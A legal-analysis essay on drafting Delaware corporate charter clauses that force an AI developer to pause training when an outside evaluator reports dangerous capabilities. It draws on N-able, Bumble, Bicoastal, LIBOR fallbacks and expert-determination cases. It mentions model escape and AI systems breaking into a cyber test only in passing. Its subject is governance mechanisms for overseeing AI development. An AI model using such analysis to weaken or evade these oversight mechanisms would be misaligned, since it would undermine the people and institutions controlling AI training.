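Under section 102(d) of the Delaware Code, a company may make any provision of its charter, with some exceptions, depend on "facts ascertainable outside such instrument". Most of the exceptions are formal details, such as the company's name, its registered office, its first directors and the number of shares it may issue. The exceptions do not include the statement of purpose or the limits on powers, so both the purpose clause and the powers clause drafted earlier can depend on a triggering fact.

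Two of the exceptions affect a pause trigger. A charter may limit the company's life to a specified date, but that limit cannot depend on an outside fact, so a founder could not use it to end the company when a model escapes. The clause that protects directors from damages cannot depend on an outside fact either. A drafter who wants to protect directors who obey a stop should make that protection unconditional, because protection that began only with the stop would depend on the fact that triggered the stop.

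*Colon v. Bumble, Inc* (Laster, 2023) traces the phrase "facts ascertainable" to a 1974 amendment that let merging companies tie the terms of a merger to outside facts. In 1983 the legislature allowed the same for the terms of stock, in section 151(a). Section 102(d), which took effect on August 1, 2004, extended the idea to the rest of the charter, according to Cooley's *2004 Delaware Code Amendments* (2004). Sections 151(a) and 102(d) have nearly the same wording, so decisions about stock are a reasonable guide to how a court would read section 102(d).

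"Facts" include any event, and an event includes "a determination or action by any person or body, including the corporation". A drafter can therefore make the pause depend on a named laboratory stating in writing that a model is too dangerous, because that statement is an action. A court can establish whether the laboratory made the statement more easily than whether the model is too dangerous, which experts could dispute for years. The company's own determinations also count, so "shall pause if the board determines" satisfies section 102(d), even though it leaves the board in control.

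A court is unlikely to reject a pause trigger merely because an outsider makes the finding, though an opponent might object that a company should not let an outsider's opinion decide something so important. In a 1994 merger case, directors had set a minimum price and let a third party decide whether stockholders would get more, and the Court of Chancery held that they could not delegate this decision. The legislature responded by amending the merger statute to let a merger price depend on a person's determination, and Section 102(d) has similar wording.

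### Why N-able's charter could not borrow a contract

SolarWinds spun off its subsidiary N-able in July 2021. Silver Lake and Thoma Bravo, two private equity firms that controlled SolarWinds, had N-able sign a stockholders agreement giving them wide rights over its board. N-able's charter made its terms on board size, vacancies and director removal "subject to" rights under that agreement. When a stockholder sued, N-able argued that those two words made the agreement part of the charter, where section 141(a) allows limits on the board.

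In *Seavitt v. N-Able, Inc.*, Laster (2024) rejected the argument that a charter can incorporate a private contract. He was surprised to find no earlier case on the question, so he relied mainly on the structure of the Delaware General Corporation Law.

Laster began with the word "facts" in section 102(d). A fact is something that exists or happens, while a provision is a clause in a legal document. The statute's examples of facts are events, determinations and actions, and it never mentions provisions ascertainable outside the charter. In Laster's view, the section lets a rule depend on outside information, but the rule itself has to be in the charter. He pointed out that a board with authority to create new preferred stock must set out the stock's terms in a document it files with the state, and cannot just refer to terms kept elsewhere.

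Another reason was that charters are publicly filed, but a private company may never publish its stockholders agreement. N-able replied that stockholders have a legal right to inspect corporate records. Laster called this protection illusory, because a stockholder would first have to suspect that an agreement existed, and would then have to keep asking in case the parties had changed it.

The parties can also change a contract without the board proposal and stockholder vote that a charter amendment requires. N-able and its investors changed their agreement in December 2021, including the sentence on when the company needs the investors' approval. If the agreement had been part of the charter, they would have amended the charter without anyone else's approval.

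Laster's last reason was an analogy with the days when each corporation needed its own act of the legislature. He regards issuing a charter today as a similar use of state power, and reasoned that a charter cannot let private parties rewrite its terms, just as the legislature cannot let them rewrite a statute. This is the weakest of his reasons, because section 141(a) expressly allows a charter to give the board's powers to other people, and no such rule lets a legislature give away its own powers. The authority he quoted is still useful for drafting a pause trigger, because it allows a legislature to set a policy and leave an official to find the facts that bring it into effect. An evaluator who reports a test result has much the same job as that official.

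Laster held that the references to the agreement were "nullities". He ignored them and gave effect to the words around them, including a valid term that let the investors set the board's size while they owned at least 40% of the stock.

That approach could produce odd results in a pause trigger. Suppose a charter says: "Subject to its safety framework, the corporation may conduct covered training." Without the opening words, the company may train whenever it likes. Suppose instead it says: "The corporation shall not conduct covered training except as its safety framework permits." Without the exception, covered training is banned permanently. A judge would probably doubt that an AI company's founders intended that, and might ignore the whole sentence instead. The stockholders would not get the pause the framework described in either case.

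### Two references to contracts that courts upheld

N-able relied on two earlier decisions in which a charter that referred to private contracts survived. Both help show how much a drafter can safely leave outside the charter.

The dating-app company Bumble gives most of its public shares one vote each, but a share carries ten votes if a "Principal Stockholder" owns it. The charter takes its definition of that term from a published stockholders agreement, where it means every signer except Bumble itself. In practice, that meant the founder, Whitney Wolfe Herd, and the investment firm Blackstone, who together had 92.2% of the votes. A stockholder argued that shares of the same class could not have different votes depending on who held them.

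Laster upheld the arrangement. The charter contained a formula that applied to every share and depended on only one outside fact, the owner's identity. He cited a 1977 case in which a stockholder had one vote for each of the first 50 shares and one vote for every 20 shares after that, and a 1987 case in which a share could gain ten votes after its owner had held it for three years. The charter always set out the method, although the outcome varied from one stockholder to another.

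In the N-able opinion, Laster explained that Bumble's charter used the agreement only to identify the parties, not to import their rights and duties. That distinction is fair, but the Bumble ruling is weaker support for borrowed definitions than it looks. Bumble's charter did borrow a definition that the parties to a private contract might be able to change, but the plaintiff challenged the unequal votes, not the borrowing.

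The other decision comes from the Delaware Supreme Court. In 1988 Mesa Holdings financed the takeover of the Singer Company. It lent $147.9 million to the company that became Bicoastal and paid $1 million for preferred stock. Bicoastal had to buy back the stock by a set date, or Mesa could elect a majority of Bicoastal's board. But the charter barred a buyback that would violate "any contract, agreement, obligation, or guarantee" of the company, and Mesa's loan terms forbade one until Bicoastal had repaid the loan. Bicoastal missed the date and went bankrupt, then offered to buy back the stock while it still owed about $73 million. Mesa refused and eventually elected three directors.

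Christie (1991), in *In Re Bicoastal Corp*, rejected Bicoastal's argument that the bar on buybacks was invalid because it depended on a legal conclusion, that a contract would be breached, rather than a fact. The company could determine whether a contract would be breached by reading the loan terms. So could its creditors and stockholders, because the contracts were either on file with the securities regulator or open to inspection as corporate records. On this approach, a fact can be ascertainable even if someone has to interpret a document to establish it.

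Christie also rejected the complaint that "any contract" was too vague. He applied the strict construction that preferred stock receives, but thought it entirely impractical to name every present and future contract in a charter. Broad wording can therefore satisfy the strict rule if it gives people fair notice of what might affect their rights.

Laster reconciled this case with his own by describing the outside input as binary, either breach or no breach. The charter did not turn the terms of Bicoastal's contracts into charter terms. But he did not address another of Bicoastal's objections, which was close to one of his own reasons for ruling against N-able. Bicoastal had argued that it and Mesa could change the charter's effect without a stockholder vote by altering the loan. Christie answered that altering the loan would not change the charter's express terms. He also treated the stockholders'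 right to inspect records as a real source of information, whereas Laster considered it illusory.

The two decisions can still be reconciled, because N-able wanted a set of governance rights to have the force of charter terms, while Bicoastal's charter depended on the answer to one yes-or-no question. Where they conflict, the Supreme Court's decision has more authority.

### Whether the N-able ruling still stands

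Saxena White, the stockholder's law firm, reports in its summary *N-able, Inc* that N-able did not appeal, so no higher court has reviewed Laster's reading of section 102(d) in that case.

The Delaware General Assembly has not amended section 102(d). The 2024 act that created section 122(18) allows governance agreements as contracts, so investors no longer need to put one in a charter. But Paul, Weiss' *Delaware Court of Chancery Holds Charters Cannot Incorporate Private Agreements by Reference* concludes that the act does not affect the ruling on what a charter may incorporate, and suggests that drafters consider minimizing references to outside documents. In 2025 the legislature amended section 102(f), on legal fees. Richards, Layton & Finger's *2026 Amendments to the Delaware General Corporation Law* (2026) lists changes to three other sections. One is section 242, on charter amendments,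 but that change concerns votes on the number of authorized shares and keeps the general procedure that Laster relied on.

The Supreme Court's Moelis decision of January 2026 weakens Laster's holding in N-able that the investors' approval rights were invalid because they were in a contract and not in the charter. After Moelis, such rights are voidable at worst. The court did not consider what a charter can incorporate from another document.

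On Laster's broad reading of Moelis, a charter that merely refers to the company's current safety framework might be voidable rather than void, because the company could lawfully have copied that framework into the charter word for word. A challenge brought many years later could therefore fail. A charter that follows every future version of the framework is harder to defend on this reasoning, because there is no obvious lawful way to let the board rewrite charter terms whenever it likes.

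### Telling facts from provisions in an AI clause

A drafter can test a clause by asking how someone could change what the company is forbidden to do. The clause depends on a fact if the change requires a new event, such as a test result or a signed report. If someone can make the change just by editing a document, the clause probably imports provisions from that document.

Consider this wording:

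"Covered training stops when the corporation's safety framework requires it."

If Anthropic's charter had contained this sentence in 2025, it would have required a pause in the cases that version 2.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy described. On February 24, 2026, the company could have removed that requirement by adopting version 3.0, without a stockholder vote or a Delaware filing. Laster saw this danger in N-able's agreement, and it is worse here because a company can change its own policy without anyone else's consent.

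A court would probably treat the charter's reference to the framework as a nullity. A stockholder defending the sentence would cite Bicoastal and argue that the framework either requires a stop or does not. That argument has some merit, because the charter itself states the consequence, a stop. But the charter leaves nearly everything else to the framework, including which abilities matter, who assesses them and when training may resume. Bicoastal also could not rewrite Mesa's loan alone, because the loan was a binding contract with a lender that wanted its money back.

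By contrast, this sentence depends on a fact:

"A stop begins when the Evaluator delivers a signed report stating that a covered model completed the Harbor test in at least 20 of 40 attempts."

Delivering a report is an action by a person or body, and anyone who has the report can see whether it contains the statement. The Harbor test's tasks are outside the charter, but they are part of the measurement and do not determine what the company must do.

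Other wordings are harder to classify:

"A stop begins when the Evaluator reports that a covered model has reached the Critical threshold in the corporation's safety framework."

The report is a fact, but the company can change the report's meaning by redefining "Critical". This wording has some support from the borrowed definition in Bumble's charter and from a case Laster mentioned in which a company's bylaws used a definition from federal securities law. But Laster stressed that private parties cannot revise a government regulation at will. A drafter can avoid the problem by copying the definition of "Critical" into the charter. References to public standards that change over time raise a separate question.

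"A stop begins if further covered training would breach any contract between the corporation and the Evaluator."

This follows the Bicoastal clause closely and is probably valid. It is a poor trigger, though, because the company and the evaluator could quietly delete the relevant promise from their contract. Section 102(d) doesn't prevent this, since it determines only whether a charter may depend on a fact.

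"When the Evaluator reports a serious danger, the corporation shall take the measures that the report specifies."

Here the report is an action, but it would also contain the rule. One report might require a two-week stop, and another might require the company to delete a model. A reader of the charter could not tell what a report would do, so the clause probably fails the requirement that the charter set out the report's effect. A defender could argue that the clause is instead valid under section 141(a) as a grant of the board's power, but then the evaluator would be more likely to take on a director's legal exposure.

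The drafter can keep some of this flexibility by putting a short list of consequences in the charter. For example, a "level 1" report could trigger a ban on any new run above 10²⁵ operations, and a "level 2" report could trigger a halt to all covered training. The evaluator would choose the level. This resembles Bumble's formula, in which the owner's identity determines whether a share has one vote or ten.

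### Stating the consequence in the charter

If a charter provision depends on an outside fact, the charter must set out "clearly and explicitly" how the fact operates on the provision. "Training is subject to the Evaluator's findings" fails this requirement, even though a finding is a fact, because it leaves unstated how a finding affects training. A reader should be able to work out from the charter alone which finding triggers a restriction, what the restriction forbids, when it begins and how it ends.

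The powers clause drafted earlier already removes the company's power to conduct covered training during a stop. The drafter could connect it to a report like this:

"A stop begins when the corporation receives a report, signed by the Evaluator, stating that a covered model completed the Harbor test in at least 20 of 40 attempts. The stop applies to all covered models. It ends when the corporation receives a report, signed by the Evaluator, stating that every safeguard listed in this Article is in place."

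"If, for any reason, the corporation has not received a report of the test result by the date this Article requires, a stop begins on that date and ends when the corporation receives the report."

The article would have to name the evaluator or explain how to choose one, and list the safeguards. If it instead required "the safeguards in the corporation's safety framework", the company could shorten a stop by removing safeguards from the framework. The sentence about all covered models prevents an argument that only the tested model has to stop.

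In the second paragraph, a late report ends the stop that began because it was missing. If that report shows 20 or more successes, the first paragraph immediately begins another stop. The words "for any reason" come from Bicoastal's charter, which gave Mesa control of the board if the company failed to buy back Mesa's stock "for any reason". A federal court had forbidden Bicoastal to buy back the stock before the deadline, and the company argued that the order excused it. Christie held that, under the charter's wording, the cause did not matter. An AI developer might similarly blame a missing test result on a broken data center or a dispute over the evaluator's fee.

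Under the clause, the stop depends on the report's finding and not directly on the model's performance. Unless the charter lets the company contest that finding, a judge can apply the clause by reading the signed report and checking the date it arrived. Stockholders also need to know about the report, since Christie relied partly on their ability to look up the facts themselves. The charter could require the company to publish each report's date and result within two days of receiving it.

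## Fixed or changing references to outside AI standards

People outside the company maintain the Harbor test, and they may release a harder version in 2028 or abandon the test in 2030. A drafter has to decide in advance what the charter will mean in either case. A fixed reference names a standard as it stood on a stated date, such as "the Harbor test, version 3.0, published March 1, 2027". A changing reference names the standard "as amended from time to time", so each new version affects the charter as soon as its publisher releases it.

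If the charter names an outside standard without saying whether later changes to it apply, a judge has to decide. When one statute cites another, American courts often read a reference to a specific section as fixed on the date of enactment, and a reference to a general body of law as including later changes. The US Supreme Court relied on that distinction in *Jam v. International Finance Corp.* (2019). A judge might apply it to a charter, but the drafter could settle the point by stating whether later changes apply.

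A fixed reference becomes outdated and can end up too strict or too lax. Even if only dangerous models can pass the Harbor test in 2027, ordinary ones may pass it in 2029, and the trigger would then stop nearly all covered training. A fixed compute threshold can become too lax because better algorithms let more capable models stay below it. The company needs a charter amendment to correct either problem.

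A changing reference lets someone with no role in amending the charter alter its effect. If Harbor replaces its easiest tasks with hard ones, a model that used to succeed in 23 of 40 attempts might succeed in 12. Training that would have stopped in May could then continue in June without a vote of the board or the stockholders.

### Why a public rule may be different

In the N-able opinion, Laster conceded that some references are close calls. He mentioned the bylaws of AIM ImmunoTech, a drug company, which took their definitions of "affiliate" and "associate" from federal securities law. Technically, he wrote, those bylaws borrowed an outside standard that could change, but private parties could not revise it at will.

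He compared this to section 394 of the DGCL, which makes the statute "and all amendments thereof" part of every Delaware charter, so each one already contains a changing reference to public law.

The passage helps a drafter but is not strong authority. Nobody in the AIM case had challenged the borrowed definition, and the case concerned bylaws, not a charter. Section 394 is also the Delaware legislature's decision about its own statute and does not extend to federal, Californian or European law. An opponent could even use Laster's comparison between charters and statutes, because courts in some states have refused to let legislatures adopt future federal rules in advance.

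A changing reference to a public rule is probably still safe, because it avoids most of what troubled Laster about N-able's agreement. Any stockholder can read the rule, and the company cannot rewrite it.

### Four kinds of outside standard

A statute or regulation is the safest choice for a changing reference, though lawmakers may change it for reasons unrelated to the charter. For example, the European Commission can adjust the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. If it raised the threshold to reduce paperwork for smaller companies, a charter that followed the Act would become more permissive too. A drafter can limit this by writing "10²⁵ operations, or any lower number that the AI Act then sets for systemic risk". Later changes to the threshold could then only tighten the charter, and repeal of the Act would leave 10²⁵ in place.

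A charter needs a fixed reference when it cites a government institute's test, because a threshold such as 20 successes means something only for a particular set of tasks. The company cannot rewrite the test, but the institute can. The UK AI Security Institute has a strong reason to replace Zero Energy, because both Astra models broke into it in every attempt they finished. Institutes also change, and this one was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025.

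If a charter refers to an industry standard and developers sit on the committee that writes it, the company helps to revise its own restriction. Stockholders might also have to buy the standard to learn what the charter forbids. For example, OpenAI cites ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems, as an influence on its Frontier Governance Framework, but the standard's publisher charges for copies.

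Copying the standard's wording into the charter avoids both problems, if the license allows it. METR (2025), a research group that evaluates AI models, has published a public-domain example of a safety framework, based mainly on the European Union's code of practice for AI developers. The example has placeholder sections and does not necessarily represent METR's idea of a good framework, so it is a source of wording rather than a finished rule.

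A company's own safety framework is the worst standard to use in a changing reference, because the company can rewrite it, as Anthropic did when it replaced its pause commitment. Even a reference to a dated version is risky, because Laster required a charter's operative provisions to be in the charter itself. A drafter who wants to use the framework's rule should copy its text into the charter.

### What OpenAI's two frameworks would have required

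Copying a framework's rule is worthwhile only if the rule would stop training. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) provides for a halt, but OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, does not. The newer framework did not replace the older one. When the newer one was published, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

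| | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest level of hacking ability | Critical | Tier 3, in almost the same words |
| Effect on development | Halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard | No halt |
| Effect on release | No release until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk | No release while the risk exceeds acceptable levels |
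| Models covered | Includes models still in development | Mainly models released outside the company |
| Scale of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident |
| Control over changes | The chief executive or a delegate decides after internal advice | The legal team oversees updates, and two boards see material ones |

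Not For Private Gain calls the newer framework "watered-down". That is fair on stopping development, but the framework counts much smaller disasters and adds manipulation and loss of control to the risks it covers.

Suppose OpenAI's certificate had contained this sentence since October 2025, and a court was willing to enforce it:

"Covered training stops when the Preparedness Framework of April 15, 2025 requires a halt to development."

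*OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI announced on August 7, 2026, that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra. That would probably not have triggered the clause. The framework calls for extra safeguards when OpenAI forecasts that a model will become Critical, but the halt applies once the model has reached that level. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on August 28 and did not designate the model as Critical until September 1, in *Path to Astra*.

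The clause might then have required a halt, but perhaps a very short one. The framework stops development "until we have specified" suitable safeguards and security controls, which does not require OpenAI to put them in place. The September 1 announcement included a section on the safeguards that critical capabilities require, so the company could have argued that the halt ended as soon as it began. A stockholder could have replied that a description of measures for one model is not a standard, and that OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. A judge would also have had to decide whether "further development" meant Astra alone or every covered model.

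Once the halt ended, the framework would still have required safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development. But the chief executive or a delegate decides whether safeguards meet that standard, and can do so without the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI may also lower its safeguards if it confirms that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable protection. Before doing so, it must judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also admit the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer.

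If the clause had followed the framework "as amended", OpenAI could have changed the rule during the dispute. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI said on August 18 that it was rewriting the framework. The new version could have removed or tightened the halt. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that a developer should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. That rule would be stronger than the 2025 halt because a run could not continue by default. Stockholders would have benefited from it only if management chose to adopt it.

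A clause tied to the Frontier Governance Framework would probably not have stopped anything. A stockholder's best argument would rest on a sentence that lets OpenAI approve a model for "continued development and internal use" if the remaining risk is acceptable. This seems to imply that OpenAI may not approve further development if the risk is unacceptable. But the preceding paragraph forbids only deployment in that case, and a judge who required clear wording would be unlikely to infer a ban on training. If the clause also incorporated later versions of the framework, stockholders might not see a material change until 30 days after it took effect, because OpenAI gives itself that long to publish one.

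A charter that referred only to "the corporation's safety framework" would also have left unclear which framework applied after May 2026, when OpenAI had two. The company could have relied on the one with no halt provision.

### What happened when LIBOR ended

A standard can also disappear, as the London Interbank Offered Rate (LIBOR) did. LIBOR was an average of the interest rates at which large banks said they could borrow from one another. Many companies issued preferred stock that paid a fixed dividend for several years and then, for example, three-month LIBOR plus 4%. The terms of preferred stock are part of a company's charter, so these charters contained a fixed formula that depended on a number an outside administrator published each business day.

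Banks had manipulated the rates they reported for LIBOR, and they were also doing less of the interbank borrowing that LIBOR was meant to measure. In 2017 the British regulator said that after 2021 it would no longer press banks to report rates. The main dollar versions of LIBOR lasted until June 30, 2023.

Many older preferred-stock terms had fallback wording for LIBOR, but their drafters had in mind a temporary failure to publish the rate, not its permanent end. The company would ask several banks for quotes and, if too few answered, would use the last published rate. After LIBOR ended, banks had little reason to answer. Three-month LIBOR was about 5.5% in mid-2023, so a dividend of LIBOR plus 4% would have stayed at about 9.5% however far interest rates fell. Changing the terms generally required a vote of the preferred stockholders, who might have wanted to keep the 9.5% dividend.

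Newer contracts provided better for the end of LIBOR. From 2019, a committee convened by the Federal Reserve recommended wording that distinguished a permanent end from a temporary gap and listed replacement rates in order. For older contracts, Congress passed the Adjustable Interest Rate (LIBOR) Act in 2022. The Act also covers stock and companies' organizational documents. It did not change contracts that named a workable replacement. If a contract named neither a replacement nor a person to choose one, a rate selected by the Federal Reserve replaced LIBOR automatically. The Act disregarded any wording that relied on polling banks.

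The new rate was based on SOFR, the cost of borrowing overnight against US government debt. SOFR is usually lower than LIBOR because the loans it measures are safer, so the Act added 0.26161 percentage points to the three-month rate to keep payments roughly the same.

Congress stepped in because more than $200 trillion of contracts used dollar LIBOR. It would not do the same for one AI company's charter, so the charter needs its own fallback rule. Relying on the last available result would be a bad rule. If a model succeeded in 12 of 40 attempts just before the Harbor test became unavailable, the company could use that score to justify training every later model. A replacement test also needs an adjustment like the one for SOFR, because 20 successes on one test may represent much less ability than 20 on another.

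### A fixed test with a successor

The clause drafted earlier starts a stop if a test result is missing "for any reason". If the Harbor test disappeared, that wording would stop training until the stockholders amended the charter. A drafter can avoid this by fixing the version, naming a successor and providing a default:

"'Harbor test' means version 3.0 of that test, identified by the digital fingerprint in Annex A. Later versions have no effect under this Article."

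"If version 3.0 becomes permanently impossible to run, version 1.2 of the Pier test, identified in Annex B, replaces it. A stop then begins at the lowest number of successes achieved on the Pier test by any model that succeeded at least 20 times on the Harbor test. If the Evaluator has not run both tests on such a model, the number is 20.

"If both tests permanently become impossible to run, a missing result does not begin a stop during the next 180 days. A stop begins after those 180 days and ends when an amendment naming another test takes effect. The corporation's refusal to pay for a test or to give a tester access does not make the test impossible to run."

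The fingerprint is a short code computed from the test's files. Any change to the files produces a different code, so a judge can check which version the tester ran without making the tasks public. If the charter published the tasks, developers could train models on them and the test would lose its value.

The second paragraph serves the same purpose as the SOFR adjustment. Suppose three models passed the Harbor threshold and succeeded 17, 22 and 31 times on the Pier test. The new threshold would be 17, so all three would still trigger a stop. To allow this comparison, the company should pay for both tests while both still exist. The fallback to 20 is arbitrary, but it gives the judge a number to apply.

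The default in the last paragraph is harsh, since the company might have to stop through no fault of its own. The 180 days give the board time to propose a new test and the stockholders time to vote. A gentler default would forbid only training runs larger than any the company has already done. If the default let all training continue, a developer would benefit from losing both tests and would have little reason to help keep them running.

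The successor wording does not help if version 3.0 can still be run but has become too easy. The charter could require the board to report every two years on whether the test still separates dangerous models from ordinary ones, and to put any replacement to a stockholder vote. Version 3.0 would apply until the stockholders approve a replacement.

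## Tying the trigger to an outside evaluator's finding

The Harbor clause depends on a report signed by "the Evaluator", but the article still has to establish who that is, what the evaluator may see and whether the company can dispute the result. The extra drafting is worthwhile because a plaintiff who relies on an outsider's report mainly has to produce it. A plaintiff who challenges the board's own judgment usually has to prove bad faith, as the investors in ThoughtWorks and TradingScreen found. A testing laboratory also knows more about AI models than a judge does and, if the drafter is careful, has no financial stake in the next model.

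A company that dislikes the evaluator's report will argue that the evaluator exceeded its authority, used the wrong method or made a mistake. Delaware judges have heard these arguments for years, mostly about accountants.

### Experts and arbitrators

An arbitrator is a private judge who hears both sides, decides the law as well as the facts, and can award damages or order someone to act. Courts rarely overturn an arbitrator's decision. An expert answers a narrow factual question in the expert's own field, such as what a building is worth, and a court decides the rest. Delaware law distinguishes the two. *Penton Business Media Holdings, LLC v. Informa PLC* (Laster, 2018) cites a survey that found 24 states keep the distinction and 22 have lost it.

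The Penton case arose from the sale of a media company for about $1.6 billion. The buyer, Informa, assigned $40 million of tax deductions to the period before the sale, which would have earned the seller about $600,000, compared with roughly $16 million if they were assigned to the period after it. The contract sent such disputes to the accountants Ernst & Young, "acting as an accounting expert only and not as an arbitrator". The seller wanted to show Ernst & Young term sheets from the negotiations, and proposed that the firm decide whether to look at them.

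An arbitrator could have decided whether the contract barred the term sheets, but Laster held that an expert with a narrow task cannot interpret the contract unless the contract grants that power. He interpreted it himself and found that it did bar them.

Calling the expert an arbitrator does little to turn an expert determination into an arbitration. In *ArchKey v. Mona* (2023), a stock purchase agreement used the word "arbitrator" for its accountant, and the purchaser tried to send the whole dispute to the accountant. Morris James' *Chancery Concludes Accountant Provision in Stock Purchase Agreement Calls for Expert Determination* reports that Laster still found an expert determination. He looked at how much authority the parties had given the accountant and treated the label as a clue. The Court of Chancery followed that approach in another accountant case, described in Mondaq's *Calling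 Your Accountant an Arbitrator Doesn't Make It So*.

The newest ruling, *Georgia Security Solutions, LLC v. NewCBN, LLC* (Laster, 2026), shows how a judge divides the work between the court and an outside evaluator. The seller of a video monitoring business was due up to $6 million more if recurring revenue passed $2.6 million. The buyer reported revenue of $2,436,639. The seller alleged that the buyer had sidelined the founder, left customers with blank invoices and pushed revenue into the following year. The contract sent disputes to an accountant whose decision was "deemed to be an arbitration award".

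Laster held on August 3, 2026, that this too was an expert determination. The accountant could measure the revenue, apply accounting rules and interpret terms closely tied to the calculation. The court would decide which months counted, whether the buyer had broken its promises and what remedy to grant. The Delaware Superior Court divided the questions similarly in a case involving 1WorldSync. According to Mondaq's *Calculation or Interpretation*, the company had left some subscription products out of its revenue figure, and the court treated the meaning of the contract's definition as beyond the accountant's task.

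A dispute over a training stop would divide along the same lines.

| Question | Who would decide | Closest contract case |
|---|---|---|
| How many of the 40 attempts succeeded? | Evaluator | Georgia Security, on the amount of revenue |
| Did an equipment fault interrupt attempt 12? | Evaluator | Georgia Security, on applying accounting rules |
| Is this a "covered model"? | Court | 1WorldSync, on what counts as revenue |
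| May the evaluator interview engineers? | Court, unless the article answers | Penton, on the term sheets |
| Did the company withhold records? | Court | Georgia Security, on the seller's right to information |

### What "final and binding" does

Lawyers often write that an expert's decision is "final and binding", but the phrase protects some findings much better than others. A lawsuit by Jason Terrell, a former director of the drug developer Kiromic, established this. Terrell held options on about a million shares under two agreements, and Kiromic believed that a waiver in a third agreement cancelled them. That agreement also sent disputes about its interpretation to a committee of Kiromic's own board, whose decision would be "final and binding". The committee took four months, decided for the company and gave no reasons. The Court of Chancery then dismissed Terrell's lawsuit.

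The Delaware Supreme Court reversed in *Terrell v. Kiromic Biopharma, Inc* (Traynor, 2023), treating the committee's role as an expert determination and holding that a court reviews an expert's legal conclusions afresh. Kiromic had conceded that, on its theory, a court could not intervene even if the committee had ignored clear Delaware law. Traynor replied that this would let a conflicted committee skew its decisions with impunity. Courts defer much more to an expert on facts within the expert's field. Traynor endorsed an earlier ruling that an appraiser's valuation binds the parties unless someone acted in bad faith or corrupted the process, for example by giving the appraiser false information.

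The committee's final answer did not stand. In *Terrell v. Kiromic Biopharma, Inc*, LeGrow (2025) found the waiver ambiguous and sent the case back again in January 2025, nearly four years after Terrell sued.

An evaluator's count of successes should therefore be very hard to challenge, but a court would not defer to its view of what "covered model" means. An evaluator who addresses legal questions can also put the findings at risk. In June 2025, the Court of Chancery set aside an accounting expert's determinations in a dispute between two data center and Bitcoin companies because the determinations implicated legal claims, according to A&O Shearman's *Delaware Chancery Vacates Accounting Expert Determinations That Implicated Legal Indemnity Claims* (2025).

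"Manifest error" gives the losing side one more ground for challenging the finding. A contract that Laster quotes in the Penton opinion barred any challenge to the accountants' decision "in the absence of fraud or manifest error". The exception covers blunders, not matters on which experts differ. A report that records 20 successes when the evaluator's own logs show 19 contains a manifest error, but a dispute over whether attempt 12 should have counted doesn't qualify. Without the exception, the company might have to stop training because of an honest mistake in addition.

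The evaluator also has to follow the method in the charter. In a 2001 English case, *Veba Oil v. Petrotrade*, a contract required an inspector to measure a fuel cargo's density by one named method. The inspector used a newer and more accurate one, and the appeal court held that the result did not bind the parties. English decisions do not bind Delaware judges, though Laster drew on English law in the Penton case. An evaluator who improved on the Harbor test's settings might give the company a similar defense.

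A law firm's memorandum on the Georgia Security ruling, Wachtell Lipton (2026), recommends that contracts specify whether the outsider is an expert or an arbitrator, who decides the limits of the role, which terms the outsider may interpret and what remedies are available. A charter could cover these points as follows:

"The Evaluator acts as an expert and not as an arbitrator. Its report is final and binding on the test settings and the number of successes, except in cases of fraud, bad faith or manifest error. The court decides every other question, including the meaning of this Article and the limits of the Evaluator's authority. The Evaluator may not grant a remedy. A stop remains in effect unless the court orders otherwise."

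This wording requires a change to the sentence proposed earlier, under which the court decides whether a triggering fact has occurred. The court should decide whether the evaluator delivered a valid report, but it should not count the successes again.

### Whether the contract cases apply to charters

These cases all involve contracts, not charters that stop a company's business, but there are good reasons to expect courts to apply the same rules to such charters. Delaware judges read charters much as they read contracts, and section 102(d)'s permission to rely on an outsider's determination would be of little use if courts redid every determination.

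Expert determination is more attractive in a charter because arbitration may be unavailable. Section 115 of the DGCL forbids a charter from keeping internal corporate claims, such as a claim that directors breached their duties, out of Delaware's courts. A charter provision that sent the whole dispute over a pause to a private arbitrator would probably violate that section. An expert's finding settles one fact and leaves the claim in court.

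A charter binds stockholders to voting rights and dividend terms they never negotiated. This weakens the objection that courts defer to experts because the parties chose them, while a person who buys ten shares in a public offering has chosen nobody.

A better objection is that a contract usually has two adversaries. In the Penton contract, the buyer and seller would each have seen and answered the other's submission to the accountants. Under a charter, only the company deals with the evaluator, and the stockholders may hear nothing until the report appears. So a judge has more reason to trust a report that hurts the company than one that helps it. In the valuation case Traynor relied on, the side that had to pay also had the right to choose the appraiser, which made it easy to hold that side to the result. The same reasoning largely applies to a company that disputes its own evaluator's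 report, but not to a stockholder who thinks the evaluator was too lenient.

The deferential standard therefore probably also applies to findings that trigger a pause. It is less certain to apply to findings that let training continue, so a drafter should give judges some reason to trust those findings, mainly by preventing the company from influencing the evaluator.

### Two deals that depended on a lawyer's opinion

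In September 2015, Energy Transfer Equity, a pipeline group, agreed to take over its rival Williams for about $38 billion, including about $6 billion in cash. Neither side had to close unless Energy Transfer's own law firm, Latham & Watkins, gave an opinion that part of the transaction "should" be tax-free. Energy prices then fell sharply, and Energy Transfer came to regret the deal. In the spring of 2016, Latham concluded it could not give the opinion. Williams's lawyers disagreed with the tax analysis and accused Energy Transfer of failing to do its part to obtain the opinion.

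The Court of Chancery found that Latham had acted in good faith and let Energy Transfer out of the merger. In *Williams v. Energy Transfer* (2017), the Delaware Supreme Court affirmed, but it read Energy Transfer's promises more strictly than the lower court had. It held that a party that promises reasonable efforts to get an opinion must take positive steps, not merely refrain from obstructing the process. A party that breaks that promise must show that its breach did not materially contribute to the failure to get the opinion. The majority was satisfied that Energy Transfer had met this burden, but Chief Justice Strine dissented.

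An AI developer would be in Energy Transfer's position if a stop began only when an evaluator reported danger. The developer would benefit if no such report came, and it could make one less likely by answering the evaluator's questions slowly or sending an old copy of the model. A promise to cooperate would help a plaintiff, but the trial would be about what the evaluator might have written with better access. The default drafted earlier avoids that dispute because a missing report itself begins a stop.

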